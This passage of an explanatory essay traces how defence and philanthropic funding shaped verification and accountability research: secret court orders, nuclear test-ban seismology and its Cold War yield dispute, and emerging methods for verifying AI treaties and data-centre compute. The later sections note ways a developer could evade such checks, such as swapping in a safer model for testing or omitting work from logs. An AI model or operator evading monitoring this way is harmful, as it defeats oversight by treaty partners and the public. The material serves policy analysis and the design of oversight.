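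The 2016 paper also covers *contact chaining*, in which investigators start with a suspect's phone and follow calls outwards. If each person has 30 contacts, three steps can reach 27,000 people. In the paper's version, the phone companies return a list of encrypted numbers that the agencies cannot read but can compare with other lists, such as tower dumps. The warrant limits the number of steps and stops the search from passing through any phone with too many contacts. Otherwise, a suspect's call to a popular pizzeria would lead investigators to all its customers.

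The researchers tested this on data from a Slovak social network, and a search that returned 27,338 encrypted numbers took less than two minutes. At the average rate they reported, a search returning 150,000 numbers would use about 8,700 seconds of the phone companies' processor time, whereas a version without encryption never used more than ten seconds.

Like SPAR's encrypted search, all this depends on the parties not colluding. If all the agencies work together, they can decrypt everything, so at least one key has to belong to a body willing to refuse the police, such as a court. The design also assumes everyone follows the procedure. Segal and colleagues acknowledged that a rogue agent might alter records to incriminate someone, and suggested preventing this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

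The 2016 paper lists funding from NSF, the Department of Homeland Security, Google and several private or academic sources. It names no defence or intelligence agency, so other funders will pay for at least some research on limiting surveillance.

### Making secret court orders accountable

DARPA helped to pay for a more direct attempt at outside control, a system for US courts that Frankle, Park and colleagues designed in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018). Judges can order technology companies to give investigators users' data, and they often seal these orders and forbid the company to tell the user. In 2016, Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. The public knows this only because Google chose to publish the figures.

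Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled surveillance requests, complained that courts often forget to unseal the orders. He also pointed out that people cannot appeal against surveillance they don't know about, and that companies have little reason to appeal on their behalf. Smith proposed giving each secret order a public cover sheet with basic facts, such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal.

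Frankle and colleagues wanted to let the public check more than a cover sheet would allow. In their system, a judge who signs an order also publishes a *commitment* to it, which is a short code calculated from the text of the order and a random number. Nobody can work back from the code to the order, and the judge cannot later substitute a different order, because its code would not match. The codes go on a public ledger that people can add to but not alter. When the seal expires, anyone can ask for the order and check it against the code.

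The investigators then publish a zero-knowledge proof that their request to the company matches the judge's order, for example by naming the same email account. The company checks the judge's signature and the ledger before it replies, then publishes a proof that the data it supplied complied with the order. In 2016, a Brooklyn prosecutor faced charges of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under this system, a forger could not produce a valid proof, because the ledger would contain no genuine order to match the request.

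If a proof pointed to a particular order, it might reveal which judge had approved the surveillance, and when. The investigators can instead prove that their request matches one of, say, 1,000 orders, without revealing which. Each proof is 287 bytes long, takes from a few seconds to a couple of minutes to produce, and can be checked in less than a second.

Judges could also use MPC to publish national statistics, as in the two-judge example above. Each judge would split a figure among the 12 federal appeals courts, and the figure would stay secret as long as at least one court remained honest. In tests, this method added up figures from 1,000 simulated judges in less than 20 seconds. When every judge took full part in the calculation, it took nearly eight minutes for 300 judges. Harder calculations, such as counting the judges who had ordered Google to hand over data more than ten times,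 could take tens of minutes.

The software cannot force anyone to record what they do. If investigators and a company secretly agreed to exchange data without using the ledger, the public would see nothing wrong. Frankle and colleagues recognised that technology alone cannot ensure that the ledger matches events. In an announcement by MIT's computer science laboratory (MIT CSAIL, 2018), Smith welcomed their work but called it a "proof of concept" that court administrators had yet to embrace.

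DARPA's money came through a grant involving IBM, and NSF and the Simons Foundation also funded the work. The same DARPA grant supported Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, which presents a related scheme and deals with the court that oversees US foreign-intelligence surveillance. Daniel Weitzner, who had warned that SPAR's technology would not remove the need for oversight, was one of Frankle's co-authors.

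### Rogaway's case against the funding

In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, argued that cryptography always affects who has power over whom, even when it looks like pure mathematics. He thought his field had largely failed to resist mass surveillance, and that military funding was partly to blame.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) appears to take power away from large organisations, because it stops cloud companies from reading their customers' data. But Rogaway thought it very uncertain whether FHE would ever be useful, so he looked at the effects that research on it was already having. In his view, it misled the public about how much privacy they had, took money from more useful research and drew talented young people into impractical work. He also thought it gave defence and intelligence agencies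 "risk-free political cover", since they could talk about protecting privacy while they went on collecting data, and that it occupied "harmless academics" who might otherwise do research that threatened the agencies.

His main example of political cover was a 2014 interview with Dan Kaufman, a senior DARPA official. Kaufman imagined organisations collecting everyone's data in encrypted form. An agency would ask a court to approve a search, and the computer would report only the number of people who matched, say 12. The court and the agency would then each turn a key to reveal the 12 names.

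Rogaway called Kaufman's sketch "utter nonsense", partly because it was unclear who would hold which keys and which data. The sketch was vague but not impossible. A few months later, Segal and colleagues published a system that specifies this for one kind of search. It divides the keys among several agencies and shows them the number of matches before any names.

Rogaway's other objection to Kaufman's plan, that the government would still be collecting everything, is harder to answer. Rogaway believed that mass collection itself does the harm, because people who know that someone is storing their words will be afraid to speak freely, whatever the government promises about later use. The objection also applies to Segal and colleagues' system if the store of encrypted records covers everyone all the time, but much less if phone companies supply records only for the places and times of particular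 crimes.

In the interview, one official defended bulk collection by appealing to FHE. This does not establish that DARPA funded FHE for that reason, and Rogaway treated the interview as a small example of a wider pattern.

Rogaway quoted an NSA employee's report on Eurocrypt 1992, a leading conference, as evidence that intelligence agencies liked how academic cryptography had developed. The employee noted that nobody had proposed new cryptosystems or found new attacks on old designs, and concluded, "I really don't see how things could have been better for our purposes."

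This is good evidence that at least one person at the NSA found the field unthreatening, but weak evidence that funding made it so. Eurocrypt 1992 took place 17 years before Gentry's discovery and, by Rogaway's own figures, about two decades before defence money became common at the CRYPTO conference. He counted by hand the CRYPTO papers that acknowledged outside funding from US sources. Fewer than 15% of these named a defence funder from 2000 to 2010, compared with 25% in 2011, the year SPAR began, and 65% from 2012 to 2015.

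Rogaway counted IARPA as a defence funder, although it serves the intelligence agencies. He also counted how many papers received any such money, not how much they received. The rise is still too large to dismiss. By 2015, a cryptographer who refused to work with defence and intelligence agencies would have given up a very common source of funding.

He also wrote that in 1996 the NSA tried to stop NSF from giving him a grant, but that the NSF official in charge refused and told him about it. According to an internal NSA history, the agency had earlier reviewed a grant application from Ron Rivest but did not notice its importance. NSF and the Office of Naval Research jointly funded the work, which led to RSA, a widely used method of encryption. The NSA's director then asked the naval office to consult the agency about such proposals in future.

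The RSA story supports Rogaway's claim that agencies try to steer research. But it also shows that a military office helped pay for a tool that lets ordinary people keep secrets from governments. Rogaway would probably reply that this was an accident the NSA tried not to repeat.

Rogaway advised colleagues to think very hard before accepting military money, because researchers cannot judge objectively whether a grant has changed their views. He followed his own advice. His list of grants includes none from the Defense Department, and he relied instead on NSF and gifts from companies such as Intel and Cisco. His successful career does not prove that a whole field could manage without military money, particularly as the Defense Department now provides more federal money for university computer science than NSF does.

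### The dispute over differential privacy

Rogaway also criticised differential privacy, because its usual description treats the organisation holding the data as trustworthy and the people querying it as adversaries. He thought the main threat came from that organisation, and from anyone who steals its data or gains secret access to it. He added that the definition considers only harm to individuals, although surveillance can harm whole communities, and that it takes for granted that someone should collect the data.

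Ilya Mironov, an expert on differential privacy, replied that the roles in the mathematics need not match those in real life. A company could treat its own analysts as the adversary and let them see only noisy answers. In the local model, people never hand over their true data. Mironov concluded that the definition of differential privacy does not favour any particular arrangement of the data.

Mironov was right about the mathematics. Rogaway accepted most of this but predicted that organisations would nearly always choose the central model, because it is efficient and familiar, and because the authorities want to hold the data. The survey of protesters shows how much efficiency matters, since with 1,000 people, protecting them from the survey's organisers makes the typical error about 20 times larger. A security agency that wants precise answers would lose a lot of accuracy without the raw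 data, so it would probably choose the local model only if a law or a court required it.

### How Rogaway's argument has aged

Some of Rogaway's case now looks weaker than it did in 2015. He doubted that FHE would ever become practical, but Heracles can check an encrypted ballot in a few millionths of a second, and DARPA funded much of the work that led to that speed. An agency that wanted only political cover would have had little reason to spend years making the technology fast.

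The work by Frankle and colleagues also counts against the idea that defence money keeps academics harmless. Another of its co-authors was Shafi Goldwasser, whose 1982 paper with Silvio Micali was Rogaway's main example of cryptography that had lost touch with politics. With DARPA's support, she helped design a system through which the public could catch investigators breaking the rules.

It is much harder to say what cryptographers would have done with other money. Rogaway most wanted them to work on messaging systems that hide who is talking to whom. He noted that about a billion people could already send encrypted messages through WhatsApp, but encrypting a message does not by itself hide the sender and the recipient. A few good DARPA-funded projects do not show how many other projects researchers abandoned or never thought of.

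Faster encryption could also make his worry about political cover more serious. In 2015, an official could not have kept a promise to search everyone's data in encrypted form, because computers could not do it on a useful scale. If chips like Heracles make such searches practical, governments will find it easier to argue for collecting everything, and citizens will have to rely on whoever holds the keys.

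## Verification research, from nuclear test detection to AI

A state may fund research that helps limit its own power if a treaty places the same limits on its rivals. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union began to discuss a ban on nuclear tests. The US government would not agree to one unless it could detect Soviet cheating, so the Defense Department funded research on detecting underground explosions. That research has a much longer record than any programme on AI, including a long public dispute over how the government used the results.

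### How the Pentagon rebuilt seismology

Fallout and sound reveal nuclear tests in the air or the sea, but a deep underground explosion may produce no detectable sign except ground shaking. When Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss monitoring, they had data from only one fully contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada called Rainier. They still agreed to recommend a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land-based monitoring posts, according to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*.

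New US tests that autumn suggested that small explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China probably had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavern could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300.

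Kai-Henrik Barth noted in *Physics Today* in 1998 that American and Soviet scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data handling. One dispute concerned the "shadow zone", roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, where seismic waves arrive unusually weak. The Americans wanted to include readings from this zone when averaging the size of their own tests, and the Soviets wanted to leave them out. Including them made the explosions look smaller. This also made a ban look harder to police, because tests would have to be distinguished from small earthquakes, which are much more common than large ones.

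An official panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner was less pessimistic. It thought a cavern would probably reduce an explosion's apparent size about tenfold, and it recommended raising national support for seismology from about $0.7 million a year to about $18 million. The government provided the money. In September 1959 the Defense Department started the programme that became VELA and assigned it to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). The seismic part was called VELA Uniform. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, including the large cost of building and running instruments.

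Before this funding, seismologists had mostly kept paper records that people outside their own institutions rarely saw. VELA planned a standard network, which grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States and all recording in the same format. The network's earthquake data gave important support to the theory of plate tectonics. By the late 1960s, Richards and Zavales wrote, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the US government had wanted in 1963, even without the network that the Geneva experts had proposed. By the early 1970s it was also clear that nearly all Soviet and Chinese earthquakes could be distinguished from a five-kiloton explosion.

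The government also funded this research because it wanted to know what weapons the Soviet Union was testing, whether or not a treaty existed. VELA therefore improved US intelligence as well as the prospects for a ban. The Soviets objected that the nuclear explosions planned for VELA's seismic research could also help develop weapons, and the Defense Department did plan to study weapons effects at the same explosions. The two sides never agreed on safeguards, and the Americans postponed the explosions indefinitely.

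Research on detecting underground nuclear tests matured too late for the first test-ban negotiations. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground, partly because they thought seismology was not good enough to verify a ban on underground tests. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

### From a tremor to a yield

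The next important agreement was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited US and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing it from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. Stations around the world could easily detect an explosion of that size, but measuring its yield was difficult.

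Seismologists start with the P wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the Earth and reaches distant stations before other waves. They measure its height on the record, *A*, and the time it takes to complete one cycle, *T*. The magnitude, *m*, is

*m* = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *C*

where *C* corrects for the distance between the explosion and the station. They average this over many stations. The scale is logarithmic, so adding one to the magnitude means that the wave is ten times as large.

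They then need a formula that turns magnitude into yield, which they get from past explosions of known size. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, gave this one for large tests in Nevada, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25*m* − 4.95

An explosion at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, produces a larger magnitude than an equal one in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, whereas the rock under the Soviet site is cooler and lets more of it through. Evernden and Marsh put the difference in magnitude, or *bias*, at 0.45, which means the waves from the Soviet test are almost three times as large. An analyst has to subtract the bias from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula.

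Suppose stations record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.1. The estimated yield depends heavily on the correction:

| Correction for geology | Magnitude used in the formula | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.10 | 473 kilotons |
| 0.20, the US government's choice in 1977 | 5.90 | 266 kilotons |
| 0.45, from Evernden and Marsh | 5.65 | 130 kilotons |

The test is far over the limit under the government's correction but legal under the seismologists'. The corrections differ by only 0.25 magnitude units, but that is enough to double every yield estimate, so under the government's correction a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would look like one of about 300.

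The government had good reason to know about this problem. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that when the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Negotiators had also come close to writing the error into a treaty in 1960, when both superpowers accepted, in principle, a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75. By later formulas, that limit would have allowed the Americans tests of about 10 kilotons in Nevada and the Soviets only about 2.5 kilotons at their main site.

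### The dispute over Soviet compliance

Evernden and a colleague, John Filson, had demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s. Evernden and Marsh wrote that the early studies came from within the Defense Department, which cleared them for publication, but that the government refused to accept their conclusions. From 1976 the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests reported Soviet explosions well above the limit. The Carter administration complained privately to Moscow, which denied any violation.

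In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously agreed that the estimates needed a correction, but chose one about half as large as the data suggested. Evernden and Marsh said the government never gave its reasons. Van der Vink and Paine described the choice as deliberately conservative, to ensure that the United States did not underestimate Soviet explosions. Such caution makes sense when planning for the worst case, but it makes the estimates poor evidence for an accusation because it biases them all towards supporting it.

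Through most of the 1980s, the Reagan administration charged the Soviet Union with "likely" violations of the treaty. The administration's supporters thought earlier governments had been too lenient. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused the Carter administration of withholding facts about Soviet tests with central yield estimates well above 150 kilotons. But those estimates depended on the correction, so they were not evidence that it was right.

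Seismologists could check the official correction for P waves against Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and are barely affected by the hot rock under Nevada. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University had published careful measurements of both kinds of wave for 33 Soviet explosions, and Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields from each. Without a correction, the P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the Rayleigh waves did. The two still disagreed with the official correction of 0.2, but matched well for the tests in Kazakhstan with a correction of 0.45. A separate method, based on P-wave travel times, also gave a bias of about 0.45.

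This evidence did not show that every Soviet test was within the treaty's limit. Even with a correction of 0.45, the five largest explosions were estimated at about 155 to 195 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought the bias might be larger still, or the local rock unusual, but they accepted that the tests might have slightly exceeded the limit. The treaty's accompanying understandings allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

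Administration officials also told Congress that random error made seismic estimates accurate only to within a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below. The error could just as easily make the test look like 600 kilotons, and a government that wanted to cheat could not know in advance whether the estimate would be too high or too low.

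Combining different kinds of wave would also have reduced the random error. If each method is accurate to within a factor *K*, and the errors of *Z* methods are independent, the combined factor is

*F* = e^(ln *K* / √*Z*)

Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 therefore reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. This would not have fixed a wrong bias correction, which shifts all the P-wave estimates in the same direction. To fix that, the Americans needed the true yields of some Soviet explosions. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data only after ratification, yet the US government cited poor verification as a reason not to ratify.

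President Reagan instead proposed a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the explosion's shock wave crushes it. The speed at which the cable is crushed indicates the yield, supposedly to within a factor of 1.3. Because the method needs preparation at the exact site, it can't detect secret tests and so can't be used to police a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post on nuclear policy, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban inside the government saw this limitation as an advantage.

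That year the two countries tried out CORRTEX on each other's territory. According to press reports, CORRTEX measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while the Soviets' distant seismic stations put the same test at 140. US officials said the test was legal. They were probably right, since the excess was well within the method's stated error, but they had been slower to make such allowances for Soviet tests.

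The dispute ended without a clear admission from the US government. In 1988 OTA, the US Congress's technology assessment office, examined whether the Soviet Union had complied. Van der Vink and Paine, who drew on its report, concluded that all the Soviet tests were within the scatter expected from explosions of 150 kilotons or less. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. For the four that van der Vink and Paine could compare with measurements from Norway, seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of 1.3, the same accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. In its February 1990 report, the Bush administration dropped the words "likely violation" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the threshold. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September.

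Later formulas support the seismologists on the bias, though perhaps not their exact figures. One from 1992, quoted by Richards and Zavales, was made for the Soviet site, so it needs no correction for differences from Nevada. It converts a magnitude of 6.1 to about 158 kilotons, slightly above Evernden and Marsh's figure but far below the government's 266.

Researchers with defence funding still reached conclusions that the government disliked. The Defense Department paid for the early studies of the bias and allowed their publication, and Evernden and Marsh reported that the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had internally reached similar conclusions about Soviet compliance. DARPA also gave universities about $6 million a year for seismology until 1983. But the government decided which number to use. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, Sykes recalled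 resistance from very conservative people, particularly at DARPA, which had built up the field.

Van der Vink and Paine blamed a conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged whether a test ban was verifiable also opposed it. They were not neutral either. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of university seismologists and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that campaigned for a ban. Their account of the statistics is convincing whatever their motives, but officials could honestly have wanted both accurate verification and more tests. The clearest evidence of bad faith is that the government repeatedly complained about missing data while turning down chances to collect it.

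### The private stations of 1986

In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk. By the time the Soviets accepted, Washington had decided that it could not supply the equipment because it had restricted technology exports after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. Later, a private organisation got American instruments close to the Soviet test site.

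Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, first thought of putting seismometers around the test site in Nevada to detect secret American explosions. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he said he realised nobody would pay for this, because it would seem to favour the Soviet Union. A colleague suggested putting them in both countries. At about the same time, Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, was proposing a private monitoring effort funded by people worried about nuclear war.

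The NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement in May 1986. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the test site, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). They chose instruments that could record higher frequencies than the ones earthquake researchers normally used, which made it easier to tell explosions from earthquakes. The project still depended on both governments. The US government had to approve the export of the seismometers, and the NRDC chairman's connections in the Reagan administration sped up the approval.

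The stations could not immediately settle the argument about yields because Gorbachev had suspended Soviet testing in August 1985 and did not resume it until February 1987. The scientists instead set off chemical explosions to measure how well the rock near the test sites carried seismic waves, which provided the kind of local calibration the dispute had lacked.

The political effect came faster. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop US tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same, although the Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992. Von Hippel and colleagues credited the Soviet display of openness with a dramatic effect on the House. They took part in the events and may overrate their influence, but the stations made it much harder to argue that Moscow would never accept monitoring on its soil.

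In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union to continue the work. The Soviets seemed willing, but the White House rejected the idea, even as a Pentagon official criticised seismologists for having "no hard data" on Soviet explosions. University seismologists then negotiated their own agreement with the Soviet Academy, and by the early 1990s their network was spreading across the former Soviet Union. Privately funded work had achieved something that defence-funded work had not in more than 25 years, although it relied on instruments and expertise that defence money had helped create.

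### Proving a claim about secret software

Seismologists can detect a nuclear test from far away because the explosion sends waves through the Earth. A computation produces no such signal, so an outsider who wants to check one needs evidence from the machine itself, which may hold secrets that its owner will not share.

DARPA's programme for this problem, Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation (SIEVE), aimed to generate statements that the Defense Department could share publicly without giving away sensitive information. Like the designers of the public ledger for secret court orders, its researchers worked with zero-knowledge proofs. Cryptocurrencies already used these, but DARPA (2019) said that the proofs they used did not necessarily scale to the more complex statements the department might want to make.

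DARPA (2021) described how zero-knowledge proofs could help outsiders who find flaws in a company's software. Publishing a flaw may help criminals, but if the finder reports it privately, the company may ignore it. A zero-knowledge proof lets the finder show everyone that the flaw exists without showing how to exploit it, which puts public pressure on the company to fix it. In principle, a researcher could do the same with a flaw in a government's software if they had a copy to study.

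These proofs take a lot of computing. *SIEVE*, a summary by Galois, one of the contractors, reports that the time needed for a proof about OpenSSL, a widely used program for securing internet connections, fell from 2 days and 23 hours in April 2022 to 7 hours and 45 minutes in March 2024. A proof about FFmpeg, which processes video, went from 1 hour and 47 minutes to about ten minutes over three years. Both became about ten times faster. That is fast enough to prove a flaw once, but too slow to check every answer from a busy AI system.

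Galois won a $12.6 million contract in April 2020, and Stealth Software Technologies won one for $8.5 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks Stealth Software to help advance trusted computing and cryptography* (2020). These are only two of the programme's awards, but they suggest a much smaller effort than VELA, which spent $202 million on seismology in 1960s dollars, which were worth far more.

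### Checking what a data centre has computed

Verifying an agreement to limit AI would mean establishing where the specialised chips are, what their owners use them for and what the resulting models can do, according to *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, a US research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Governments may soon need to do this, since the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI.

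*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) surveys several verification methods that researchers are developing. It reports on a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, held by the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. Most of the methods can check *inference* (the use of a finished model to answer questions) more easily than training.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** can show that a particular model produced a particular answer. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and a checker can verify such a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a developer says that multiplying tables *A* and *B* gives table *C*. If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. The checker picks a random list, *r*, of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the product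 with *C* times *r*. That takes about three million multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the comparison exposes the error at least half the time, so after 20 random lists the chance of missing it is less than one in a million.

This simple check reveals the tables to the checker. In a zero-knowledge version, the developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, as judges would for their secret orders, and the checks then work on the hidden numbers. Checking stays fairly easy, but the developer has to do far more work than running the model takes, historically many orders of magnitude more. Researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and *AViD Workshop 2026* calls real-time proofs for the most advanced models an "increasingly plausible prospect in coming years".

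Such a proof can show that a company is running the same model that an outside evaluator tested. This is valuable because a company could otherwise submit a safer version for testing and run a different one. The proof cannot show whether the model is safe or what the company is doing on other machines.

In **recomputation**, a more direct method, the developer logs the model's inputs and outputs, and a checker later reruns a random sample on a trusted machine. If 1% of the entries are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. For a log of 100,000 entries, the checker would repeat only 0.3% of the work. The same approach could cover training if the developer saved copies of the model along the way and the checker reran randomly chosen stretches between consecutive copies.

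The results may not match exactly even if everyone is honest. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the answer. A calculator that keeps three digits turns 100 plus 0.4 into 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 101. Running a large model takes an enormous number of such additions, and the chips may do them in a different order each time. A researcher from Harvard presented a prototype at the workshop that avoids this problem. But the checker still needs somewhere secure to run the secret model, and a developer can leave forbidden work out of the log.

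Confidential computing uses features that many processors and some AI chips already have. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key. A remote inspector can then confirm that the expected model and program are running unaltered. This avoids the heavy computation that a cryptographic proof requires, but the inspector has to trust the company that designed the chip and whoever manages its keys. Chinese inspectors might therefore distrust American chips, and vice versa. The protection is also weak against someone who can physically open the machine, and existing versions are usually impractical for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

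Physical sensors are the method most like seismology. Instruments outside the computers could record how much power the chips draw, which would roughly indicate what kind of task they are doing. This lack of detail is an advantage when a country worries that inspectors will steal its commercial secrets. The sensors also do not depend on reports from machines that a hostile government controls. At the workshop, two researchers described early work on sorting tasks by their power use.

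AI verification might run into a dispute like the one over yields. Someone will have to decide which pattern of power use counts as training a forbidden model, just as someone had to choose the correction for Soviet rock. If a government uses its own chips to calibrate the sensors and applies the results to a rival's chips, it may accuse the rival of a breach that never happened. The parties could reduce this danger by running agreed test computations in each other's data centres before the limits take effect, much as the NRDC's scientists set off chemical explosions near the test sites.

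None of these methods rules out a secret data centre. For known sites, Mauricio Baker of RAND has proposed checks on the chips' memory. An inspector might ask an operator to fill the memory with random data and then quickly answer questions about it. If the data takes up all the space, there is no room for a hidden model. This might also avoid replacing the hardware in existing data centres.

### Who pays for AI verification

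Most of the visible funding for this work in 2026 comes from philanthropies and non-profit groups. The workshop's organisers offered research grants, and its publicity carried Longview Philanthropy's logo. Coefficient Giving, another large philanthropic funder, was running a programme to help people start organisations in the field. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, offered $10,000 for each winning proposal and help finding further funding. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya writes that about 40 people met for several days at an earlier workshop on AI treaties, initiated by the Future of Life Institute.

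Companies have their own reasons to fund verification research. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that "signs" a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a specific set of weights. This would help the company detect tampering by an employee or an intruder, so it would increase the operator's control even if no outsider checked the signatures.

*AViD Workshop 2026* lists no defence or intelligence agency among its opportunities, but the list is meant for potential recruits and is not a survey of funding. Agencies may be paying for related work elsewhere or in secret. SIEVE's research on faster proofs could also help with AI, though DARPA did not set it up to police an AI treaty. Still, there is no public sign of a programme like VELA, in which a security agency pays for a whole new discipline because its government is negotiating a treaty.

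In 1959, funding for research on detecting nuclear tests followed within months of the talks. If governments begin serious negotiations on AI, their agencies will have the same reason to want good verification, since each will need to catch the other side cheating. But as with nuclear testing, an agency that wants to keep training powerful models may resist verification. It could call every method unproven, and there would be enough real uncertainty to make that argument credible.

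A reciprocal treaty also does little for a country's own citizens. During ratification of the test treaties, the Soviet Union gave the US government the yields of five past explosions. Cochran testified that a Soviet official had told him the Soviet government was willing to publish data from the 1988 joint experiment, but the US government would not release it. A former American negotiator declared that the two sides had never agreed to publish the data. The NRDC and a group of lawyers sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, but the court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved. American voters had thus been unable to judge their government's accusations using facts that Soviet officials knew about their own tests.

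## How an agency's mission becomes a research agenda

Seismologists had a well-defined problem in detecting Soviet nuclear tests, but armed forces that want AI they can rely on have a much vaguer one. Officials have to turn it into questions that a university team can answer, and they make choices at every step, including whom to invite to the first meeting and which teams to fund for another year. AI Forge, a programme that DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026, is a useful case study because its organisers have published many of the documents.

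AI Forge pays universities to study interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA uses "AI control" to mean techniques for building AI that reliably does what people intend, and "adversarial robustness" to mean a system's ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack. The three subjects come from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead a programme on them with NSF and the AI centre at NIST.

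### The January workshop

To arrive at specific research questions, DARPA brought together eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other government officials in January 2026. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, the list of research challenges published in June, the participants reached a consensus on the challenges. DARPA, NSF and NIST's centre guided the final text, which also drew on conversations with the people who wrote the AI Action Plan.

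DARPA's accounts of the workshop mention only people who build AI systems or use them for the government, and no academics, judges or civil-liberties groups. The people mentioned probably know better than most academics how military AI goes wrong, but they are likely to take the government's plans for AI as given and ask how to make them work.

The June list shows signs of this. According to its introduction, national security needs AI that can act too fast for traditional human oversight. An outsider might first ask whether AI should act that fast. Another passage concerns *continual learning*, in which an AI system keeps learning from new data while in use. The challenge "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". A researcher who suspects that armed forces should not use such systems would struggle to get money from this challenge to study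 the question.

### Whose control the challenges would increase

The list's 15 challenges, five for each subject, can be sorted by who stands to gain control. A challenge could help outside control if its main product is a record, test or standard that people can use without access to the model's internal workings. Otherwise it helps only operator control.

| Subject | Operator control only | Could also help outside control |
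|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Finding the internal causes of a model's behaviour; automating explanations; tracing the decisions of AI agents | Finding the causes of slow-building failures from behaviour alone; evaluating scientific results produced by AI |
| AI control | Making models easier to steer; confining agents to a secure environment; correcting agents while they work | Keeping a verifiable record of where a system's parts came from; tests that predict performance in real use |
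| Adversarial robustness | Resisting poisoned training data; resisting attackers who adapt; protecting groups of agents; protecting continual learning | Common benchmarks for resistance to attack |

Five of the 15 challenges could help outsiders. A few cases are debatable because the challenges on steering and poisoned data also include requests for tests, though mainly as a by-product of building better models.

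None of the 15 descriptions names a court, a legislature or the public as an intended user. They refer instead to operators, decision-makers, certification officials and unspecified "stakeholders". So even the five more promising challenges would help outsiders only if someone gave them access. For example, the record of a system's parts should show exactly what is running. A court that had approved one version of a surveillance system and suspected that an agency was using another would also want that information, but the agency would hold the record.

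The challenge on adaptive attackers might even make outside control harder. DARPA wants defences that detect subtle probing of a system and take countermeasures. An auditor who sends thousands of unusual queries to learn how a system behaves would look much like an attacker.

Still, outside control of an AI depends partly on the operator's control of it. An army that cannot predict or restrain its own AI cannot promise a court or a treaty partner that the AI will stay within limits. Solving the ten challenges in the middle column may therefore be necessary for lawful use, but it would not make the operator more willing to obey the law.

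### From a challenge to a contract

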